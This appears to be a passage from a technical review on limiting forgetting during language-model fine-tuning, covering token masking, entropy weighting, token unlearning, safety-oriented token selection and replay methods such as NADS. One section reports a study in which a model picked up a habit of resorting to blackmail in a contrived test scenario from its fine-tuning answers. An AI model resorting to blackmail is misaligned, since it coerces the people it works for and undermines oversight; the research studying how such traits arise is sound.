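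The correctness of the training answers affected performance on the target task but hardly affected how well the model retained its other capabilities. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama only on its own wrong answers to MBPP, its MBPP score fell from 59.3 to 56.1, but it scored 80.2 on ARC-Challenge and 77.0 on GSM8K, both higher than the base model's scores. Training on the reference answers, which were all correct, cut the GSM8K score from 72.6 to 18.5.

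The less harmful answers all had low perplexity. For Llama, the average perplexity of the MBPP answers was 4.83 for the ground truth, 1.69 for the rephrased versions and 1.16 for its own answers. On MATH the figures were 2.45, 2.11 and 1.34. The ground-truth answers also had sharp spikes in perplexity at tokens to which the model assigned very low probability.

### Masking the surprising tokens

If the spikes do the damage, there may be no need to write new answers. Wu and colleagues tested this with Selective Token Masking (STM). Before training, the base model reads every reference answer once and assigns each token a probability $p_{\text{base}}$. A token's perplexity is $1/p_{\text{base}}$, and the loss skips every token whose perplexity exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

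$$L_{\text{STM}}(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad m_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } 1/p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) > \tau \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They used $\tau = 2.5$, which masks tokens with a probability below 0.4. These made up 20% to 24% of all tokens in their data. The model still reads a masked token when it predicts the ones that follow, but it is not trained to produce that token.

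In an invented example, a clinic trains a model on its own replies. A patient asks when the clinic closes on Friday, and the answer is "Folks, the clinic closes at three."

| Token | Probability | Perplexity | Loss | In training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folks | 0.002 | 500 | 6.21 | Masked |
| , | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.22 | Kept |
| the | 0.50 | 2 | 0.69 | Kept |
| clinic | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.22 | Kept |
| closes | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.22 | Kept |
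| at | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.22 | Kept |
| three | 0.10 | 10 | 2.30 | Masked |
| . | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.22 | Kept |

Masking two of the eight tokens removes 82% of the loss. One is a quirk of style that the developer may not care about, but the other is the closing time.

On the real tasks, masking kept other abilities within 3% of the base model and raised the target score in three of the four cases. It also needed much less GPU time than Self-Output (4.5 minutes compared with 16.8 hours to prepare the MBPP data for Llama). The most extreme tokens seem to cause much of the damage in some cases. For Gemma trained on MBPP, masking only the 6% of tokens with a perplexity above 1,000 reduced the average loss from 38.2% to 2.9%. When Gemma was trained on MATH, the same threshold masked 2.5% of tokens and raised the GSM8K score only from 19.0 to 24.9, compared with 58.5 for the base model. A threshold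 of 25, which masked 9.3% of tokens, raised the score to 49.7.

In control experiments, Wu and colleagues masked a random quarter of the MBPP tokens, and Gemma lost 8.6% on other abilities instead of 38.2%. Masking the least surprising quarter worked about as well. So roughly three-quarters of the benefit on Gemma came from training on fewer tokens, regardless of which ones. On Llama, random masking made forgetting slightly worse, at 40.4% compared with 34.7%. Masking the surprising tokens worked best for both models, but the share of its advantage that came from the choice of tokens differed between them.

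### Smaller weight changes or a gentler run

Wu and colleagues attribute the protection to smaller changes in the weights. A surprising token has a high loss and usually a large gradient, so training without such tokens should change the weights less. After training Llama on MBPP, they measured a LoRA update of size 17.75 with ground truth, 7.31 with rephrased answers, 6.53 with Self-Output and 0.55 with STM.

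The direction of the update must matter as well as its size, as the first-order approximation implies. For Gemma, the update was slightly larger with rephrased answers (5.78) than with ground truth (5.69), but other abilities fell by 3.2% with rephrased answers and 38.2% with ground truth. Wu and colleagues also used weight decay and dropout, two standard ways to restrain training, to produce a Llama update about as small as STM's. That model lost 11.2% on other abilities, whereas the comparable STM run gained 1.9%.

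Another run in the same comparison gives an idea of the noise in these scores. It used a penalty on KL divergence, and the reported size of its update rounded to zero, yet its MBPP score rose by 2.2%, or five problems out of 378. STM's gain on MBPP was 3.1%, or seven problems.

A lower learning rate removes most of the problem without any masking. The ground-truth runs for Llama on MBPP used a rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and they reduced other abilities by 34.7% and lowered the target score. At $10^{-7}$, training on every token reduced other abilities by 1.6% and raised the target score by 1.3%. STM's best target gain was 3.2%, so it beat a well-tuned ordinary run by about four Python problems and two percentage points of retention. Its practical advantage is that the learning rate needs less tuning. With STM, Llama's target score rose at every rate from $10^{-7}$ to $2 \times 10^{-5}$,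 and other abilities hardly fell at any of these rates, but at $10^{-4}$ the target score dropped by 3.6%.

Much of the damage from training on the reference answers may also have been to the model's answer format. The GSM8K grader looked for the final number after a specific marker, and a model that has just trained on bare Python code could easily stop writing that marker. Mistral 7B scored exactly zero on GSM8K after training on the MATH reference answers, which is hard to explain as a loss of arithmetic alone. This fits the idea that the way answers are written does harm, but the harm could be shallower than the scores suggest. Refusals of dangerous requests hardly changed with any of the methods.

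### When the surprising token is the lesson

In the clinic example, a model trained with the mask learns to say that the clinic closes at some hour but doesn't learn which hour. *ssToken* similarly objects that choosing tokens by their loss alone can discard tokens that matter for the meaning. The clearest case so far is Prashant and colleagues' experiment with invented authors, in which skipping the most surprising tokens prevented nearly all learning.

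MBPP and MATH were a mild test of this objection, because both models could already do part of each task and learned nothing measurable from ordinary training. Translation from a language the model has barely learned is a harder test. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models on about a million sentence pairs and tried a version of STM that masks a fixed share of the most surprising tokens. COMET is an automatic score for translation quality, and the general score averages eight benchmarks.

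| Training | Amharic, 1B model: COMET | Amharic, 1B model: general | Spanish, 8B model: COMET | Spanish, 8B model: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.6 | 44.9 | 86.0 | 66.8 |
| All tokens | 71.5 | 38.6 | 87.0 | 55.8 |
| Masked (15% for Amharic, 25% for Spanish) | 65.9 | 39.1 | 86.5 | 53.0 |

Masking reduced the gain in Amharic by over a fifth and preserved only half a point more general ability. On the 8B model, it did worse than ordinary training on both measures, and the same happened with Arabic. On the 1B model, however, masking had preserved about four points more general ability than ordinary training for both Spanish and Arabic. Scholz and colleagues had only slightly retuned the settings for the larger model, so the reversal may be partly due to a poor choice of the share of tokens to mask.

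Their explanation is that the mask depends only on the model's predictions for translation data. It can limit how much the model changes on sentences to translate, but the loss still doesn't measure its behavior on other prompts. Masking also didn't help the model follow instructions about the translation itself. The 8B model's average score for following requests about formality, grammatical gender and length fell from 71.1 to 32.3 with ordinary training and to 32.5 with masking.

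A surprising token can mean two things, and Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, try to separate them. The model may be unsure what comes next, in which case the token is something to learn. Or the model may be nearly certain of a different token, and the training then has to overturn a strong belief. They call the second case a "confident conflict" and blame it for most forgetting. Entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens, tells the two apart. Their method, EAFT, multiplies each token's loss by

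$$\tilde H_t = \frac{H_t}{\ln 20}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy over the 20 likeliest tokens. In the clinic example, a model that gives ten possible hours a probability of 0.1 each has an entropy of $\ln 10$, so "three" keeps a weight of 0.77. If the model was 98% sure that the answer would begin with "The" and thought ten other openings equally unlikely, "Folks" gets a weight of about 0.05. The fact survives and the quirk mostly disappears, which STM could not manage.

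EAFT improved mathematics scores nearly as much as ordinary training. Ordinary training raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 43.8 to 66.5 and lowered its general average by 3.2 points, while EAFT raised the score to 65.5 and lowered the general average by 1.1 points. TALR, which gives less weight to any improbable token, reached only 59.5 and lost 4.9 general points, a much weaker result than it had on Magicoder. However, TALR matched ordinary training on GLM4-9B, and two of the three mathematics tests have only 30 problems each.

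Tokens the model already predicts confidently still contribute to what it learns. When Diao and colleagues completely masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, instead of giving them less weight, the mathematics average on Qwen3-4B dropped to 65.6, compared with 69.3 for EAFT and 68.3 before any training. They also acknowledge that EAFT is unsuited to correcting outdated facts. If the model is sure that the clinic closes at five, but it now closes at three, EAFT treats "three" as a confident conflict and suppresses it.

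Confident conflicts can't explain the forgetting in translation. Scholz and colleagues found that fewer than one token per batch was both improbable and at a position where the model was confident, although thousands met one of the two conditions. EAFT recovered only two of the 11 points that the 8B Spanish model had lost in general capability.

There is better evidence that the choice of tokens affects learning. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) describes a method that masks tokens by entropy and KL divergence. Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 45.7% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, on the first attempt, compared with 35.0% when trained with a random 10% of tokens masked and the same extra penalties.

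### Tokens to unlearn

Others select tokens to improve learning rather than to limit forgetting. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, point out that even good examples contain phrases that are redundant or harmful for the task. Taheri Ghahrizjani, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting*, go further and train the model away from such tokens. They first fine-tune a reference model on separate data, and then score each token by how much its loss fell:

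$$Q(y_t) = \ell_{\text{base}}(y_t) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_t)$$

The model learns the 70% of tokens with the highest scores in the usual way. For the other 30%, training raises the loss, with a weight that grows from zero to about 0.25 over the run. They applied the same idea to whole examples and to tokens, using a general instruction mixture and five benchmarks:

| Training | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
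|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.6 | 37.4 | 42.7 |
| All tokens | 30.4 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| Drop the worst examples | 30.9 | 46.4 | 52.2 |
| Drop the worst tokens | 32.4 | 48.8 | 55.1 |
| Unlearn the worst examples | 31.6 | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Unlearn the worst tokens | 34.9 | 52.2 | 59.3 |

Choosing tokens beat choosing examples in every pair, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. Nearly all the benchmark scores rose, so this is evidence about learning rather than forgetting. The clearest case of forgetting was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where ordinary training lowered the 1B model's score from 63.8 to 59.8. Dropping the worst tokens gave a score of 60.2, and unlearning them gave 65.4.

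The scoring rule could fail badly on facts. If every reply from the clinic starts with "Folks", the reference model learns to predict that token, and it scores well. The clinic's closing time was not in the reference model's training data, so the loss on "three" may not fall, and training would then make the model less likely to give the right answer. Wu and colleagues tried a related rule on MATH, with a reference model trained on the same reference answers, and masked the tokens that had not become more predictable. Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 58.5 to 1.1.

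In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) protect safety with TOSS, a method that uses two reference models, one trained on harmful answers and the other on useful ones. TOSS masks the 10% of tokens whose probability under the harmful model is highest relative to their probability under the useful one. They trained Llama 3 8B on 90,000 ordinary examples mixed with 22,000 harmful ones, and GPT-4o compared its answers with those of a model trained on all the data, so a win rate of 50% means no difference. TOSS won 89% and 88% of comparisons on two safety tests and 68% on the target task. SEAL, which drops whole examples, won 58% and 69% on the safety tests and 57% on the target task.

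That comparison disadvantaged whole-example selection, because about 20% of the examples were harmful and SEAL could drop only 10%, so even a perfect choice would have left half of the harmful ones in. But Li and colleagues also found that the largest shifts towards the harmful model came in the first few tokens of the answer, where a refusal would normally begin. Masking the first five tokens of every answer improved safety but made the model worse at the target task, because those tokens also carry useful information. They measured only safety and performance on the target task, so the effect on other abilities, such as mathematics, is unknown.

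### Changing the author or dropping the prompt

Filtering can also fail because the remaining answers teach the same thing. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-related traits come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which makes the fine-tuning data an obvious place to remove them. A follow-up from the same interpretability team in June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, investigates why this often doesn't work. It covers three traits:

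- **Date confusion:** the model doubts that the year is 2026 when it summarises recent documents.
- **Blackmail:** the model resorts to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.
- **Negative emotion:** the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

The researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model without these traits. They kept the prompts fixed and varied the source of the answers: Gemini 3.1 Pro, two other models, or the models that generated Olmo's original data. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers and largely disappeared with the others. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed, regardless of which model wrote the answers, so the source of the answers was not the main cause of that trait.

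They then experimented with only the 734 of the 10,000 prompts for which Gemini's answer, Olmo's answer or both mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on these prompts removed date confusion, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail with the 540 prompts for which an answer involved role-play. Conversely, Gemini's answers to just those prompts were enough to produce the trait in a model trained on Olmo's answers to the rest.

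Replacing an example does more than deleting it, however, because it also adds a demonstration of how to behave on the relevant prompts. After a deletion, nothing in the data covers those prompts directly, and behaviour learned from Gemini's other answers can carry over to them. The researchers don't know what in those other answers carries the trait. It could be milder versions that the filter missed, or the model may learn from the whole set what kind of assistant it is meant to be. They consider subliminal learning unlikely, because it involves a model picking up traits from unrelated data written by a model with the same starting weights, and these two models started from different weights. Blackmail is the harder trait to interpret, since Olmo rarely recognised the opportunity for it.

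These traits are habits that a model picked up from its training answers, while forgetting is the loss of an ability it already had. Flash also started without any instruction training, so it had little assistant behaviour to lose, and the team did not test mathematics, code or other languages. The narrower lesson for coresets is that the choice of who or what writes the answers can change behaviour far from the task, and that dropping the examples that look responsible may not undo the change. The result also suggests that if a model's own writing style preserves its abilities, training on self-generated answers may preserve its bad habits as well.

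## Choosing data that preserves old abilities

Rewriting answers and masking tokens make the target data less harmful, but the loss still measures only the target task. Replay adds examples that exercise old abilities. In the worked example of the oracle, a small share of such outside data cancelled harm that no selection from the pool could avoid. A selector for replay has to decide which old abilities the model should rehearse.

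### Replay, distillation and missing data

The plainest form of replay trains on old examples with the ordinary next-token loss. In distillation, a frozen copy of the base model reads the same text, and the loss penalises the new model for predicting differently:

$$L_{\text{KD}} = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

The examples that supply this penalty form the constraint set. If one of them contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", ordinary replay would teach the model the mistake, while distillation would only keep the probabilities of "Sydney" and "Canberra" where they were before fine-tuning.

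A constraint set can therefore come from almost anywhere, which is useful because developers seldom have the data that produced the base model. Marek and colleagues note that pretraining data is often enormous, proprietary or unavailable, and *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) adds storage and privacy as limits on replay. Jupiter-N is an exception because its developers started from Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data is public. According to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), this let them replay some of the original conversations along with text from the unmodified model.

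A model can also generate its own replay data. Marek and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that opens a text, and it produced the beginnings of a clinical trial report, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program. They then fine-tuned it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware. A KL penalty on such samples almost eliminated the average drop in performance on three tests of science and general knowledge, as did the same penalty on pretraining data from a different model, OLMo 3. Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model had to learn an unfamiliar kind of text.

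Replay is limited by the model's spare capacity, whichever examples are chosen. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, which left it little capacity to learn anything new. It failed to learn the Spanish text well under a strong penalty and lost some of its English under a weak one. A similar model trained on 20 tokens per weight improved in Spanish without getting worse in English.

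Nobody selected the replay text in these experiments. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise reports that open web data with a KL penalty greatly reduced forgetting without hindering the new task. If any reasonable text works for replay, selecting it carefully adds little benefit.

### Scoring candidates by drift

The NADS experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest otherwise. Their method looks for examples on which fine-tuning would change the model's predictions most:

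1. Fine-tune a copy of the base model on the target data with no protection, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out target examples. They call this copy the navigator.
2. Run the base model and the navigator on every example $x$ in a pool of synthetic candidates, and compute the score $u(x)$ below.
3. Pick a set of examples that have high scores and differ from one another.
4. Go back to the base model and train it on all the target data, with the loss $L_{\text{target}} + \lambda L_{\text{KD}}$. The distillation term uses the chosen set, and $\lambda$ is 5.

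The score averages, over the tokens of the example, the drift in the predictions multiplied by a confidence gate:

$$u(x) = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{nav}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\; e^{-\gamma H_t}$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the base model's prediction and $\gamma$ is 0.7. If the base model assigns all the probability to one token, the gate is 1. If it splits the probability equally among ten tokens, the gate is 0.20, and with a hundred it is 0.04. A change in the model's prediction after "12 × 12 =" therefore counts for much more than an equally large change in its prediction of how a poem begins.

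DualSFT also measures drift with a partly trained copy, but uses it only to choose target examples. NADS measures drift on outside examples and then trains on them.

The third step maximises

$$\sum_{i \in S} u_i + \beta \log\det\Big(I + \sum_{i \in S} z_i z_i^\top\Big)$$

where $z_i$ is the average of the model's last-layer internal states on example $i$. As in FisherSFT, the determinant makes a near-duplicate worth little. Adding examples greedily would be slow with hundreds of thousands of candidates, so NADS compresses each $z_i$ to 256 numbers, rescales them to reduce their correlations, and ignores the correlations that remain. It gives every candidate a weight, takes 50 gradient steps on the weights and keeps only the largest ones after each step. On the final set, ignoring the correlations changed the diversity term by 2.4%.

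The navigator shows where an unprotected model drifts, but the protected model could drift elsewhere. To check whether it did, Zhang and colleagues ranked the candidates again with the final model. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the navigator's, and the two shared 78% of their top-ranked examples.

### NADS against other replay methods

The candidates were 300,000 instructions and answers that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had generated. Each method chose 5% of them, or 15,000. Besides random choice, Zhang and colleagues compared NADS with three older methods:

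- **InsCL:** *InsCL* (2024) decides how much to replay from each earlier task by comparing its instructions with the new ones. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of movement that would turn one collection of points into the other. Within a task, it favours examples with complex and varied instructions.
- **LER:** This method borrows the Leitner system for flashcards, in which a learner reviews difficult cards more often. It schedules old examples according to how well the model currently handles them.
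- **Mix-cd:** Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Rehearsal Scheme for Catastrophic Forgetting Mitigation during Multi-stage Fine-tuning*, look for "collateral damage", meaning examples that the base model got right and the new model gets wrong. They divide the old data into groups, such as languages, and count the damage among the examples already replayed. If 30 of 100 Estonian examples had gone wrong and 5 of 100 French ones, an Estonian example would be six times as likely to come up next.

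These are the results for training on all of Magicoder, with the general average first and HumanEval second:

| Replay examples | LLaMA3.2-3B | Gemma3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no fine-tuning | 42.96 / 28.16 | 47.24 / 35.77 | 63.12 / 61.05 |
| None | 37.47 / 45.13 | 40.33 / 58.17 | 57.52 / 75.82 |
| Random | 37.80 / 41.77 | 40.47 / 54.11 | 57.66 / 72.45 |
| InsCL | 40.87 / 42.02 | 45.06 / 55.62 | 60.34 / 71.29 |
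| LER | 40.49 / 43.12 | 45.43 / 56.09 | 61.15 / 72.15 |
| Mix-cd | 41.43 / 42.58 | 45.38 / 55.87 | 60.75 / 71.37 |
| NADS | 42.52 / 44.39 | 46.39 / 57.88 | 62.21 / 74.46 |

NADS avoided 84% to 92% of the loss in general ability and kept 91% to 99% of the HumanEval gain. The three older methods avoided 50% to 74% of the loss, and random replay avoided 2% to 6%. This may not be a fair test of the older methods. They normally choose from real data for earlier tasks, and Zhang and colleagues had to write their own versions of LER and Mix-cd because no code was available.

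After mathematics training on MetaMathQA, NADS avoided 93% of the loss of old abilities on LLaMA3.2-3B and 79% on Gemma, and GSM8K scores were within 1.4 points of ordinary training. The one test on general instructions used LLaMA3.2-3B and a single seed. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the average on an instruction-following benchmark from 29.8 to 36.3 and lowered MMLU from 56.9 to 53.4. With NADS the scores were 39.9 and 55.9, so the constraints seem to have helped the target task as well in this test.

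### How much the choice of constraints matters

The methods compared above differ both in which examples they choose and in how they train on them. To isolate the effect of selection, Zhang and colleagues ran another comparison using LLaMA3.2-3B and Magicoder, in which they varied only the selection and kept the distillation loss and the number of constraints fixed. They tested other selectors, sets drawn only from candidates with low, medium or high scores, and versions of NADS with one part removed.

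| Constraint set | General average | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.47 | 45.13 |
| Random | 37.96 | 41.91 |
| Chosen by perplexity | 38.76 | 42.02 |
| Chosen for diversity | 38.04 | 41.27 |
| From the lowest-scoring fifth | 37.82 | 41.78 |
| From the middle fifth | 39.38 | 42.52 |
| From the highest-scoring fifth | 41.78 | 43.81 |
| NADS | 42.52 | 44.39 |
| NADS without the drift | 37.64 | 42.31 |
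| NADS without diversity | 40.21 | 42.83 |
| NADS without the confidence gate | 41.26 | 43.17 |

Choosing constraints with NADS gave a general average 4.6 points higher than choosing them at random. By comparison, the averages for LESS, FisherSFT and SPICE differed by less than a point on each model when these methods were used to select target examples. Random constraints also lowered HumanEval scores more than the NADS set did, so they restricted learning without protecting much general ability. Most of the advantage comes from the drift score, since a set chosen by the gate and diversity alone was no better than a random one. A NADS set of only 3,000 examples gave a general average of 39.25, higher than the average with 15,000 random examples. Beyond 15,000 examples, the average hardly changed.

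The random set did little better than the set from the lowest fifth. It contains candidates from every part of the ranking, so it should have done about as well as the middle fifth. Unlike the random set, the sets from each fifth were also chosen for diversity, though diversity alone added almost nothing.

Another test combined constraints with the selected tenths of Magicoder. Here too, every constrained run used the same form of distillation loss. For each selector, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate navigator on the selected examples. These are the general averages:

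| Target data | No constraints | Random constraints | Navigator's constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.47 | 37.96 | 42.52 |
| 10%, LESS | 40.73 | 39.69 | 41.90 |
| 10%, FisherSFT | 39.97 | 38.84 | 41.42 |
| 10%, SPICE | 40.37 | 39.69 | 42.03 |

With the navigator's constraints, training on all the data preserved slightly more general ability than training on a selected tenth, and scored higher on HumanEval (44.39 compared with 42.06 to 42.76). So in this experiment, a coreset added no protection when the loss already protected old predictions, although it would still save computation.

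Adding random constraints to the coresets lowered retention by 0.7 to 1.1 points. This is surprising, because a penalty for moving away from the base model should help or have very little effect. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to noise and redundancy in the candidate pool. Different learning rates could also have contributed, since they tuned the rate for each method.

Marek and colleagues got nearly complete protection without selecting their replay text, which is hard to reconcile with these results. One difference is that their text resembled pretraining data, with stories, research reports and code, while all four candidate pools that Zhang and colleagues tried consisted of synthetic instructions. A random sample of broad text may already cover most of the abilities a model is about to lose. The choice of examples clearly mattered for the Qwen-generated pool, but a developer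 with a better source of replay text might gain much less from a selector.

### The price of the extra data

NADS needs a complete extra training run before the final one. On LLaMA3.2-3B, training the navigator took 15.8 GPU-hours, scoring the candidates took 5.2 and the final training took 23.8, so the whole process took nearly twice as long as the final run. Qwen3.5-9B took 113 GPU-hours in total, in similar proportions. Choosing the set from the scores took about a minute of GPU time.

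On LLaMA3.2-3B, training the navigator with LoRA cut training time by about a quarter and memory by 84%, and lowered the general average by only 0.16 points. The choice of checkpoint matters more, since using an earlier or later one as the navigator lowered the general average by 0.8 to 1.5 points in five combinations of model and dataset. A navigator that has barely trained shows little drift, and one trained too long shows drift that the final model may not share.

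The candidates also come from a model with 72 billion weights, 24 times as many as LLaMA3.2-3B. Distillation doesn't copy the larger model's answers, but the method depends on that model's text to bring out the smaller model's abilities. Zhang and colleagues used an existing pool, but a developer who wanted to protect a rare language or a private document format might have to generate one. Zhang and colleagues found that the source matters, as a pool of 70,000 instructions did worse on several tests than the larger pools. The selector can't directly protect an ability that no candidate exercises.

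TALR, which reduces the weight of surprising tokens, needs neither a navigator nor outside data. In the same Magicoder setting, it reached a general average of 41.44 on LLaMA3.2-3B and 45.94 on Gemma, 1.1 and 0.5 points below NADS. Its HumanEval scores were 0.9 and 1.8 points lower than those of NADS. So TALR provided most of the protection with far fewer resources, at least on these benchmarks.

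### Replay with known forgetting

A navigator only estimates what the final model will forget. Several experiments from 2024, on models that are small and old by current standards, instead used the examples the model actually forgot. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected a model's mistakes one at a time, training for 30 steps on each wrongly answered question. During each correction, they replayed 24 old examples using distillation. The old data covered 36 tasks with 100 examples each, and a typical correction made the model forget between 1% and 10% of the examples it had previously answered correctly. Even at 10%, a random draw of 24 would include only two or three forgotten examples.

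To find the truly forgotten examples, they ran the updated model on all the old data. They also trained a forecaster that predicts forgetting from a learned comparison of the new example with each old one, plus a record of how often earlier corrections had made the model forget that old example. The table gives the percentage fall in correct answers on the old data after the whole series of corrections:

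| Replayed examples | BART0, all weights | FLAN-T5 Large, LoRA | FLAN-T5 Large, all weights | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.27 | 5.46 | 3.30 | 4.38 |
| Random | 5.77 | 3.27 | 1.13 | 1.91 |
| A coreset of the old data | 3.57 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| Forecast to be forgotten | 1.63 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Truly forgotten | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

Replaying random examples avoided 38% to 66% of the forgetting. Replaying the examples that the forecaster predicted would be forgotten avoided 82% to 97%, and replaying those that were actually forgotten avoided 83% to 99%. None of these methods reduced the share of corrections that lasted. Forgetting was measured on the same old data that supplied the replay examples, which favours methods that replay the forgotten ones, though Jin and Ren report the same trends on separate validation data.

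A model can forget things that seem unrelated to what it has just learned. In one case, correcting FLAN-T5's answer to a question about public relations research made it classify "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as not duplicates. The correction had lowered the model's internal scores for the words "not" and "duplicates", with "duplicates" falling slightly more. This didn't affect the public relations question, where neither word was a plausible answer, but the two words had been almost tied in the question about duplicates, so a small change reversed the answer.

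Bai and colleagues tested replay in a different setting, with total computation held fixed. In both of their preliminary experiments, replaying a mix that was half known collateral damage gave a better trade-off between old and new tasks than uniform random replay. Mix-cd, which only estimates where the damage is, also beat random replay on sentence classification, question answering and translation from Danish, and it replayed at least twice as many damaged examples as random replay did. Coresets of the old data, chosen before the new training began, did worst because the selection could not account for the new task. Jin and Ren had found a coreset better than random replay, so a coreset of old data is not reliably better or worse than random replay.

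In *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, Jin and Ren moved from single corrections to fine-tuning on whole tasks, using OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on documents they never replayed. Replay weighted by true forgetting consistently beat random replay, but selection by perplexity did not, nor did selection by the dot product of gradients, which they tested on the smaller model.

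Methods that use gradients to predict side effects rely on a first-order approximation that covers only a single small step. Over a whole fine-tuning run on OLMo-1B, the gradient dot product's correlation with actual forgetting was only about 0.06. Similarity of wording or of internal states predicted forgetting no better. A trained copy of the model avoids this problem because it shows the drift after many steps.

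Jin and Ren also found a way to estimate forgetting with less computation than testing every old document. They tabulated how much each of 85 tasks made the models forget each of about 140,000 documents, and found that three patterns explained more than 69% of the variation. For a new task, they measured forgetting on just 30 documents and used the table to predict the rest, much as a film service predicts a viewer's ratings from those of similar viewers. Replay guided by these predictions reduced the loss on unseen documents by a statistically significant amount in most settings. On ordinary benchmarks, however, OLMo-7B-Instruct's scores on the most forgotten tasks were only slightly better than with random replay, and the difference was not statistically significant.
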